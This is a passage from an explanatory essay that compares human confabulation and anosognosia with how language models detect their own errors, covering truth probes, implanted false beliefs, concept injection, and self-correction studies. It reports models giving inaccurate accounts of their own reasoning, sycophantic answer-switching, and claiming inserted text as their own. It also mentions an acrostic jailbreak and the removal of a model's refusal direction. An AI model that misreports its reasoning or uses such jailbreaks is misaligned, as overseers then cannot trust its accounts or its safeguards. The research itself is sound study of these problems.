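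The same probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lying. In that test, the model answered a science question, then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. The test focused on cases where the model switched its answer. In a comparison that left out the ethical statements, probes trained on ordinary statements transferred better to this test before post-training (0.74) than after it (0.62). Post-training therefore seems to change where the signal is as well as what the model says.

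A probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lying together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind often fails to find it. Their first conclusion is well supported, but the combined probe was tested only on kinds included in its training, so it could still fail on a new one.

### Wording, plausibility and familiarity

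The main objection to these results is that true and false statements usually differ in other ways too, and a probe will use whichever difference separates its training examples. The simplest such difference is wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurately wording alone separates true statements from false ones by training classifiers on short runs of letters and words from the text, without any activations. A probe has to be more accurate than these classifiers to show that it detects more than wording. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, the classifiers' accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99, so the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on those statements is very little evidence that it detects truth.

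Transfer gives the objection much less room. Garg trained the text classifiers on the number statements and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where they scored 0.49. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.97 on the same test. Garg expresses this as the share of the available improvement that the probe achieves:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

Wording therefore doesn't explain the best transfer results well. But this kind of text classifier doesn't measure how plausible a statement is, so it can't rule out plausibility as an explanation.

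One way to control for plausibility is to train a probe on non-factual text labelled only by whether the model assigns a token high probability. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained such probes and then applied them to true and false statements. Because these probes are trained without truth labels, any success they have at sorting the statements is a baseline that a truth probe should beat before anyone concludes that it detects more than plausibility.

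A probe that classifies a model's own answers as right or wrong can also rely on their length and phrasing. Bhandari and colleagues added "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to predict whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length alone could not predict the result. They trained the probes on trivia with three small models and tested them on two other collections of questions. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on the first and 0.57 to 0.68 on the second, which asks about obscure subjects. The new probes beat conventional ones in five of six comparisons. With Gemma 2 2B, for example, they scored 0.74 against 0.65 on the first collection and 0.65 against 0.54 on the second.

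This control has a gap because the best of these probes are non-linear and can combine two clues. If short answers are more often right, a non-linear probe can learn that "True" tends to be correct after a short answer and "False" after a long one, without any information about truth. A linear probe can't combine the clues unless the model has already done so, and the linear probes mostly scored lower. The new probes also read a different token from the conventional ones, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge, so the labels may not fully explain the improvement.

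Familiarity is the most serious rival explanation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of error. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about her might produce "Portland". For Barack Obama, it might produce "Chicago", because the two names occur together so often. Both answers are wrong, but the second comes from the same association that correctly completes a sentence about where Obama studied.

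To separate the two kinds, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A probe distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The number of Wikipedia page views for the subject, a measure that uses no activations, scored 0.87 for unassociated errors and 0.48 for associated ones.

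Much of a probe's success may therefore come from detecting that the model has little to go on. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that internal signals help most where knowledge is absent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors for relying on the name as heavily as correct answers do, which made some similarity inevitable. A score of 0.69 is also compatible with a weak signal beyond familiarity. But associated errors are not rare for the subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 34% for unassociated errors.

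These errors, which attach a real association to the wrong question, are also the ones most like Mrs. B's reception. A probe that measures familiarity would miss them, just as familiarity alone isn't enough to answer correctly in the second run of Schnider's picture task.

### When the model has learned something false

If training has taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it will give 450°F when someone asks for a recipe. Its activations may contain no sign that the number is wrong, because the number matches what the model has learned. A probe that detects what the model treats as true would classify the answer as true.

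Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all agreed with the claim. For most kinds of claim, a probe trained on unrelated general knowledge tended to rate the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity. A persuasive prompt often had the same effect on the probe, but models that got the claim from a prompt often gave it up when challenged, so the probe's rating doesn't show how firmly a model holds to a claim.

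A stricter probe did better. The team implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unaltered subjects. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, so its training data included other implanted falsehoods labeled as false. The probe detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Some of its success may have come from side effects of the method. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe responded partly to whether a statement seemed hypothetical or unusual, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text.

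Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reach a similar result without a truth probe. They used their "Jacobian lens" to translate middle-layer activations into the words those activations make more likely, then counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. After training on documents that supported a particular falsehood, the model no longer showed this response to that falsehood, but it still showed it to other false facts, so the signal still worked but relied on one piece of knowledge that was now wrong.

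A conversation can change a probe's readings without any retraining. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's internal states, using basic questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few reversed answers, after which the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which in its training examples had always been the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set to get a probe that this trick could not reverse.

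The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. When the team replayed a discussion in which a chatbot talks about its own consciousness, the probe's readings reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed roughly the same for basic facts. A script written by another model had a similar effect, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker one. A developer who checks a probe only on general knowledge could therefore miss a failure on the subject being discussed.

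A probe of what the model treats as true could still catch answers that conflict with the model's own knowledge, if the probe was trained on cases like the sycophantic ones. It can't be expected to catch a falsehood that the model has learned as fact, and more training data of the same kind won't fix this.

### What a successful probe proves

If a linear probe works on new subjects and clearly beats the text floor, the activations contain information that helps separate true statements from false ones, and a weighted sum can extract it. The strongest results above support this for simple facts. They come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well probes would work on the best commercial models of late 2026.

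The person who builds the probe also supplies the labels, which the model lacks. Obeso and colleagues got theirs from web searches, and those labels determined which of the countless possible weighted sums the probe would compute. The model may not compute the same sum when it answers a question. A developer can connect the probe to an alarm or use its score as a reward in training, but the probe would be just as accurate if the rest of the network didn't use the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

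## Does the model use what its internal states contain?

Researchers call a change to a model's activations an intervention. They can make such changes far more precisely than clinicians can alter a patient's fast check, so models are easier to study than people in this respect.

### How Claude recognises a familiar name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model usually take part in many unrelated computations, so the team trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. It is made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The team traced how these features affect one another, then tested the resulting diagrams by strengthening or weakening features in the original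 model. For example, Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when the team replaced the Texas features with California ones.

The same method suggests why Haiku declines some questions. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it has no definite record of him. When the team instead gave it the start of a sentence to complete, it wrote that he plays pickleball. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen their activity. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress that group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

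The interventions mostly supported this account. When the team turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the features down for Jordan, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

The circuit may also explain some fabrications that occur without intervention. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. When asked about Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper.

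This evidence is causal but incomplete. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the team had to force features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown subjects in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Changing these features could make the model decline questions about subjects it knew or invent facts about ones it didn't. The features came from the pretrained model but also influenced the chat version, so post-training may have linked an existing familiarity signal to declining. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that such interventions work even where the model has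 learned something false. For example, Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai in Arabic. The signal therefore seems to track whether a subject is familiar, not whether the model has the facts right.

### Is familiarity a feeling of rightness?

The recognition circuit is a reasonable candidate for a fast check. It works automatically, and familiarity prevents a more cautious response, much as a feeling of rightness prevents the slow check in Gilboa's account. Haiku's default of declining to answer unless something signals familiarity also fits Gilboa's account better than Turner and Coltheart's, in which people accept a memory unless something tags it as suspect.

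But a feeling of rightness concerns a memory that has already come to mind, while the recognition circuit responds to the name in the question. The circuit is more like what psychologists call a feeling of knowing, the sense that one could answer a question, before trying to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that the circuit appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. A check based on recognizing the name would be little help with sotorasib, because the drug's name is equally familiar whether the model goes on to write G12C or G12D.

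Confabulating patients also seem to have kept a similar ability to tell when a name is unfamiliar, since most say they have never heard of Princess Lolita, a made-up person. A model whose recognition circuit had failed completely would probably invent details about her.

Haiku's mistake about Karpathy looks more like one healthy people make. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by the psychologist Asher Koriat, which found that people's apparent insight into their own memory comes from shallow cues such as familiarity, not from direct access to it.

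Information can also be present in a model for some time before it affects the text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to explain, and refused only when it reached the next sentence. Partway through the first sentence, features for bomb-making were already at roughly 80% of their level in an openly worded request, which Haiku refused at once. But the probability of a refusal at that point was only about 5%. The model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence seems to have outweighed the bomb-making features, and features that mark the start of a new sentence then helped trigger the refusal.

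### Putting words into a model's mouth

To check an answer, as opposed to a question, a model would have to compare what it wrote with something it had computed earlier. Lindsey, who also led the Haiku study, tested whether Claude models do this. He recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. The difference, v, roughly represents the concept of bread. He could then plant the concept by adding v to the activations h at one layer:

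h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength.

In the test, the model reads a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and says what word comes to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident. But when Lindsey had planted the matching concept while the model was processing the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often. It also made up reasons why the word had come to mind, one so odd that the model then backed away from it.

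In the controls, planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did planting the matching concept after the word had appeared. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its state before the reply, not just on whether the word suited the sentence. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other Claude models.

"Bread" is easy to disown here, much as Napoleon is easy to reject as the builder of the Ark. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used more plausible text in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as for independent video games over blockbusters, and inserted text, presented as the model's own, that favoured the other option. They then asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said so in 9% to 35% of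 cases, depending on where they had inserted the text, and raised no false alarms. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95% of the text inserted into its reasoning, compared with about 35% with the standard question.

Opus 4.5 also often reacted to inserted text without identifying it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its own preference in 28% of cases while still claiming it had written the reply. When they inserted the opening of its current answer, it more often identified the text as foreign but continued in the same direction. Across the eight models, detecting the text and resisting it were almost unrelated (r = 0.08). A model could return to its preference without checking earlier text, by working out its answer again.

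### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey also told models that he would plant a concept in half of the trials and asked whether they detected one. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported a concept before writing the word, and named it correctly, in about 20% of trials. None of the commercial models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a planted concept. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean was still calm.

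Other teams have since tried this on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) planted 821 concepts in two very large models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and also removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests. The Qwen and Llama figures in the table are the highest for any layer and count only coherent replies.

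| Model | Source | Reported a planted concept | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models were much better at reporting that something was there than at naming it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is, and then guess.

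The controls also show that the models are suggestible. At one of the layers where Qwen's reports seemed most trustworthy, planting a concept led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that layer, so suggestibility doesn't explain the whole effect.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are detecting changes in their own activations. They added trials in which they planted nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were a planted concept or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B also labelled these prompts as planted concepts. When the team added "a manipulated prompt" as a third option, Llama's answers were close to chance, and Gemma couldn't tell the two manipulations apart either.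 This suggests that the models were responding to anything unusual. Such a response would catch fabrications only if they were unusual to the model, and the fabrications in Kazei's study had nearly the same token probabilities as correct answers.

Results also vary a lot with the setup. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the models in the table. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that a "yes" from an open model only shows that the planted concept has distorted its output. A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a test in which the experimenter plants a concept in one of five sentences and the model has to say which one, so a bias towards "yes" would not help it pass. Larger models did better. This result would be good evidence that the models can use a change in their activations, though a general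 signal that something is wrong might be enough to locate the change.

Macar and colleagues also studied the mechanism in Gemma, where features soon after the altered layer respond to the disturbance and suppress later "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". This resembles the recognition circuit in Haiku, where signs of familiarity suppress a default refusal. The pretrained version of Gemma had no such circuit and reported a planted concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been planted.

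### Invented explanations

Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't always reveal the computation it used. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other works out that it must end in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. But when the team asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method works, but it isn't the one they had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

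People do this too. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient who had had this surgery a chicken claw, which only his left hemisphere could see, and a snow scene, which only his right hemisphere could see. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he answered, using his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

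Healthy people can confabulate too. In choice-blindness experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Opus 4.5 did something similar when it claimed inserted arguments as its own. By contrast, models usually disowned "bread" unless Lindsey had also altered their activations.

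Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to a 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. As they read it, people really can notice that something is unusual, but they make up their account of what it was. An invented explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a check that healthy people have. Such explanations are also a reason not to rely on a model's own account when investigating an error.

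### The gap between internal and expressed uncertainty

A model may also have a usable signal and fail to express it. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which Qwen and Llama denied detecting a planted concept, and translated the activations at each layer into probabilities of "yes" and "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without a planted concept, but it fell in the late layers. *Latent Introspection* found a similar pattern. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in AI, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

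Macar and colleagues' result without refusals supports the same conclusion. Post-training seems to have trained models to deny having internal states, so they report less than they can detect. But a planted concept is very different from ordinary doubt about a fact, so these figures don't show how much doubt a model leaves out when it answers a question about sotorasib.

Ackerman's Delegate Game comes closer to measuring that. In the best model, uncertainty had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with decisions to delegate, after allowing for how hard the questions looked. Squaring that correlation shows that uncertainty accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those decisions. This may slightly understate how much the model uses its uncertainty, because a yes-or-no decision generally can't correlate perfectly with a graded quantity. Information seems to be lost twice, because the internal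 signal is an imperfect guide to correctness and the model then uses only part of it.

Better prompting can narrow the second gap. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that asking models to reflect on their own thinking makes their stated uncertainty match their internal uncertainty more closely. They also cite research in which models fabricated with high certainty across many tasks. More faithful reporting wouldn't help with those errors, because an accurate report would still show high certainty.

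## Does examining its own output help a patient or a model notice errors?

A model that gives a wrong answer despite some internal sign of doubt might still catch the mistake by rereading what it wrote. Clinicians have tried something similar with stroke patients who don't know they are paralysed, showing them videos of themselves.

### Patients who watched themselves on video

The first of these patients was LM, a 76-year-old woman whose left side was completely paralysed. She said she could walk and clap her hands, and she had false memories of walking around the ward and dressing without help. Such patients usually go on denying their paralysis even when someone moves the limp arm into view. In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues filmed LM answering questions about her condition and played 90 seconds of the film back to her. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou,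 2014) reports that LM immediately remarked that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of her paralysis a month later. Her scores on tests of memory and planning had not changed, but her depression score was now above average.

Recovery was less straightforward in later patients. *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (Besharati, 2015) describes ED, an 88-year-old woman who scored 8 out of 10 on a scale of unawareness before her first video session and 4.5 after it. Five days later her score had returned to its original level. It fell to 1 after a second viewing but rose to 5 the next day. Six weeks after the stroke she fully accepted that her arm was paralysed, yet she insisted that she could walk and blamed the bars on her bed for keeping her there. She needed three more sessions, with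 extra footage of her legs, before she accepted that her leg was paralysed too. When the examiner asked during this period whether she could get out of bed without help, she answered, "No I can't, yet I think I can."

FG, a 70-year-old retired builder, was still denying his paralysis almost three months after his stroke. During his only video session, he began to admit that his arm and leg were weak, but his ratings of what he could do did not improve significantly until about two weeks later. When the examiner asked whether he could lift his leg, he said that he could, but acknowledged that it had not moved in the video.

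This is very little evidence. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found nine treatment studies. Three used video, and those three included four patients in all. The fourth patient, whom Allum, Whittaker and Green describe in *Knowing and not knowing*, improved dramatically and then relapsed. Many patients also recover without treatment. In a study of 58 people with right-hemisphere strokes, 38% were unaware of their paralysis after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. LM and ED might therefore have recovered anyway, and repeated questioning can teach a patient which answer the examiner expects. But ED's score fell immediately after each of her five viewings, which is hard to attribute to gradual healing. FG's denial had also lasted long after most patients recover.

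### Why a view from outside might succeed

Unlike looking down at her own arm, watching a video lets the patient see herself as another person would, and at a time when she isn't trying to move.

The second difference matters if the problem lies in how the brain monitors movement. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will look and feel like. In anosognosia, the prediction may override the evidence that nothing happened. Fotopoulou's group tested this in 2008 with a realistic false hand. Patients more often believed that the motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they expected someone else to move it. A patient watching a video has no such intention at that moment. *On-line anosognosia* (Shenker, Wylie and colleagues, 2004) describes a related case in which a man with no loss of sensation noticed his own involuntary movements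 only when he saw them on delayed videotape.

An outside perspective may also help by itself. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* compared 17 patients who were unaware of their paralysis with 17 who had right-hemisphere strokes but were aware of their condition. The unaware patients acknowledged more of their own paralysis when questions were phrased in the third person than in the first. The phrasing made no significant difference to the other group. FG also judged another paralysed man's abilities more accurately than his own. But he watched a film of that man half an hour after watching one of himself, so either film could have contributed to his later improvement.

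Besharati and colleagues describe a patient with a severe brain injury who confabulated and was unaware of his memory problems. His interviewer told him about a man with a similar injury who had found his memory difficulties upsetting, and asked why the man might have felt that way. Over a series of such conversations, the patient became more aware of his own memory problems and seemed to confabulate less.

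Even so, a video can only help a patient notice an error if it shows the error. LM's film showed an arm that did not move. A film of Mrs. B describing last night's reception would show her giving a plausible account, with nothing to contradict it. A model that rereads its own wrong answer about sotorasib has much the same problem, because the answer may also look plausible and contain nothing that contradicts it.

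### A model with a deliberate injury

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tried the clinical experiment on language models in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. They used quantization in place of the injury. Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision, and developers often use it to save memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software has to round every parameter. The team made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using several rounding methods.

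They then asked each model whether it had been modified in any way, whether it was quantized, and how many bits its parameters had, using 240 versions of each question. The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit originals did. Some 4-bit models reported quantization more often, but the results depended so much on the rounding method that the team did not count this as awareness. To imitate the video treatment, they showed each model an answer it had written to an ordinary question, then repeated the questions about the model itself. This produced no consistent improvement.

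The text contained very little that could have helped a model notice quantization damage, although the damage was obvious in the models' activations. Izawa and colleagues had the original model read answers written by the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and trained a probe on that model's activations to tell which version had written each one. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. A second probe, trained on the activations of the three versions themselves as they processed identical prompts, was close to 100% accurate from the first quantized layer through the middle layers and stayed above 80% in the final third.

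Training gave the models some access to that trace. The team trained one small adapter to report the number of bits for all three versions of a model. The question was the same for every version, so the adapter had to rely on differences in the activations. It reached 100% accuracy on the rounding method used in training, even with new wordings of the question. It failed with other rounding methods, and it labelled all the 8-bit versions as 16-bit. Its accuracy dropped sharply even when the software just rounded parameters in groups of a different size. The adapter had learned to recognise particular kinds of rounding, which is of little use for noticing an impairment that nobody anticipated.

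Quantization is an imperfect stand-in for brain damage, and a worse one for a gap in knowledge. For three of the four models, the 8-bit version's average score on two general benchmarks was within 0.2 points of the original's, so these versions had almost no deficit to detect. Other versions were severely impaired, including a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B that lost 43 of the original's 69 points on one benchmark, but the main results average such cases with much milder ones.

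The questions were also about the cause of the deficit rather than its effects. A doctor asks a patient like LM whether she can lift her arm, not which artery was blocked, and the equivalent question for a model is whether its answer is right. Finally, rounding disturbs every computation in the model, but a model that has never learned someone's birthday may otherwise work perfectly. Showing that a probe can recognise rounding therefore doesn't show that a missing fact would be as easy to detect.

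### Asking a model to check its answer

In the simplest form of self-verification, a model answers a question, receives a second prompt to look for mistakes, and then keeps or revises its answer. Early papers on such methods, including Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, reported improvements. But in 2023 Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback, and in a 2024 survey Kamoi and colleagues argued that unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate the benefits. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history and notes that some of the reported gains depended on feedback from the correct answers. For example, if an experimenter stops the revisions as soon as the model is right, the model can fix wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones. A user who doesn't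 know the answer can't tell when to stop.

Without that help, the change in accuracy depends on two rates:

change = (1 − a) × f − a × s

Here a is the share of answers that were right the first time, f is the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, fixes 30% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. The change is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.015, so checking lowers its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. To improve at 90% accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A good model therefore needs a much more selective check than a poor one. Results remain mixed, and the 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* describes unaided self-correction in arithmetic, common sense, planning and code as often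 harmful.

### Its own errors and other people's

A model that misses an error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as saying that 1 + 1 is 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

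Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when a mistake is in its own reply rather than the user's message. A model that fell from 80% to 28% would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Two commercial models had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

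This pattern resembles that of the patients who knew more about their paralysis from a third-person perspective, but it may have a more mundane cause. After the user's mistake, the model starts a new reply, while after its own, it has to interrupt or extend a reply that already sounds finished. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the text's position. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. In several collections of ordinary post-training examples, the typical answer contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical answer contained between 30 and 170 such words. Training on the ordinary examples therefore exposes a model to very few replies that state something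 false and then take it back.

Tsui also found a direction in the activations of a Llama and a Qwen model that corresponds to the difference between the two positions. Shifting the activations along that direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. So the models' ability to correct these errors depended on who appeared to have written them.

The effect was far smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented models' uncorrected errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of the planted errors were ones that the models could recognise, because the experiment required it. A model's natural errors are more likely to be ones that it can't recognise in anyone's text, so presenting them as someone else's can't be expected to help the model catch most of them.

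A model can also be too lenient with its own work. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger (2026)* tested ways of choosing between several solutions to the same problem. Given the same solutions and instructions, models judged their own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did. Because of this leniency, self-checking made results worse overall. The independent checker was a different model, so some of the gap may reflect greater ability rather than greater impartiality.

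### Models that already check as they reason

Reasoning models write phrases such as "wait" without prompting and often revise an answer before the user sees it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions? (2026)* points out that asking such a model to check again tests something slightly different, because the model has already deliberated. If the second check adds little, the first may have found most of the errors the model could find.

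The results from Stav and colleagues fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, while the weaker DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 35.3% to 47.0%. But longer checking doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models reinforced their mistakes through faulty reflection. Some of the models' outputs repeated the same flawed step or gave an answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. Developers can also train models to verify answers, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners (2026)* reports that this helps even quite small models.

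### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Whether self-verification works depends heavily on the task. The clearest successes in the study by Stav and colleagues came from satisfiability problems (SAT), in which the model has to make a logical formula true. A small example is

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Setting A and C to true and B to false works, which anyone can confirm by reading the three brackets in turn. Finding such a solution is harder, because the number of possible combinations grows from eight with three variables to more than a thousand trillion with fifty. Checking a proposed solution still takes just one pass through the formula, and a model can do it using only the information in the question and its answer.

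Stav and colleagues compared these problems with multiple-choice questions from BBEH and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table shows what happened when two models reviewed their answers. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts. The Gemini Pro results are from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except those on Humanity's Last Exam, which are from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

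| Task and model | Right before → after review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT, Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, Gemini Pro | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

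On SAT, the models fixed most of their errors and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained a point, because it had many more wrong answers to fix. It may have changed its wrong answers just as often, since a change from one wrong option to another doesn't count as a fix. Haiku had so few right answers on that test that many were probably guesses, which would explain why it kept so few of them. Both models gained slightly in accuracy while revising many answers indiscriminately.

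The team also had two other models rate each BBEH task for how easy its answers are to verify. Self-correction tended to help more on tasks that were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). It also helped more on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54), perhaps because a second attempt at a long argument can avoid a mistake made in the first. Recommending a film scored low on both ratings, and reviewing the recommendation brought little or no benefit. The question gives no rule for deciding which film is right, so the model can only replace one opinion with another. Haiku did the same in Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue has to point to several words at once. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

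Checking an isolated fact from memory is about as hard as recalling it. A model that never learned Adam Kalai's birthday can confirm that its answer is a real date, but not that the date is his birthday. Similarly, it can check that a reference has an author, a year and a journal, but a fabricated reference will usually have all three. Rereading is more likely to help with sotorasib, because the model sometimes gives the right mutation. If its second answer differs from its first, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

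## Can a faulty self-check be trained?

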